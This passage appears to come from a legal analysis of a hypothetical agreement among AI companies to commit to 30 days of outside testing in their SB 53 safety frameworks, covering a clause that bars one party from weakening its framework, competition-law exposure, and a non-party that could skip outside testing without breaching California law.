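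Clause 21 also bars B from avoiding its obligations by using its right to revise the framework. If B published a weaker version anyway, California would apply that version to later releases, but A and C could sue B for making the change.

The clause would not protect the agreement from competition law. SB 53 requires B to follow its framework but not to include 30 days of testing in it, so the three companies would still be responsible for having agreed on that period. D could also publish a framework with no outside testing, and as long as D followed it, California would have no breach to penalise.
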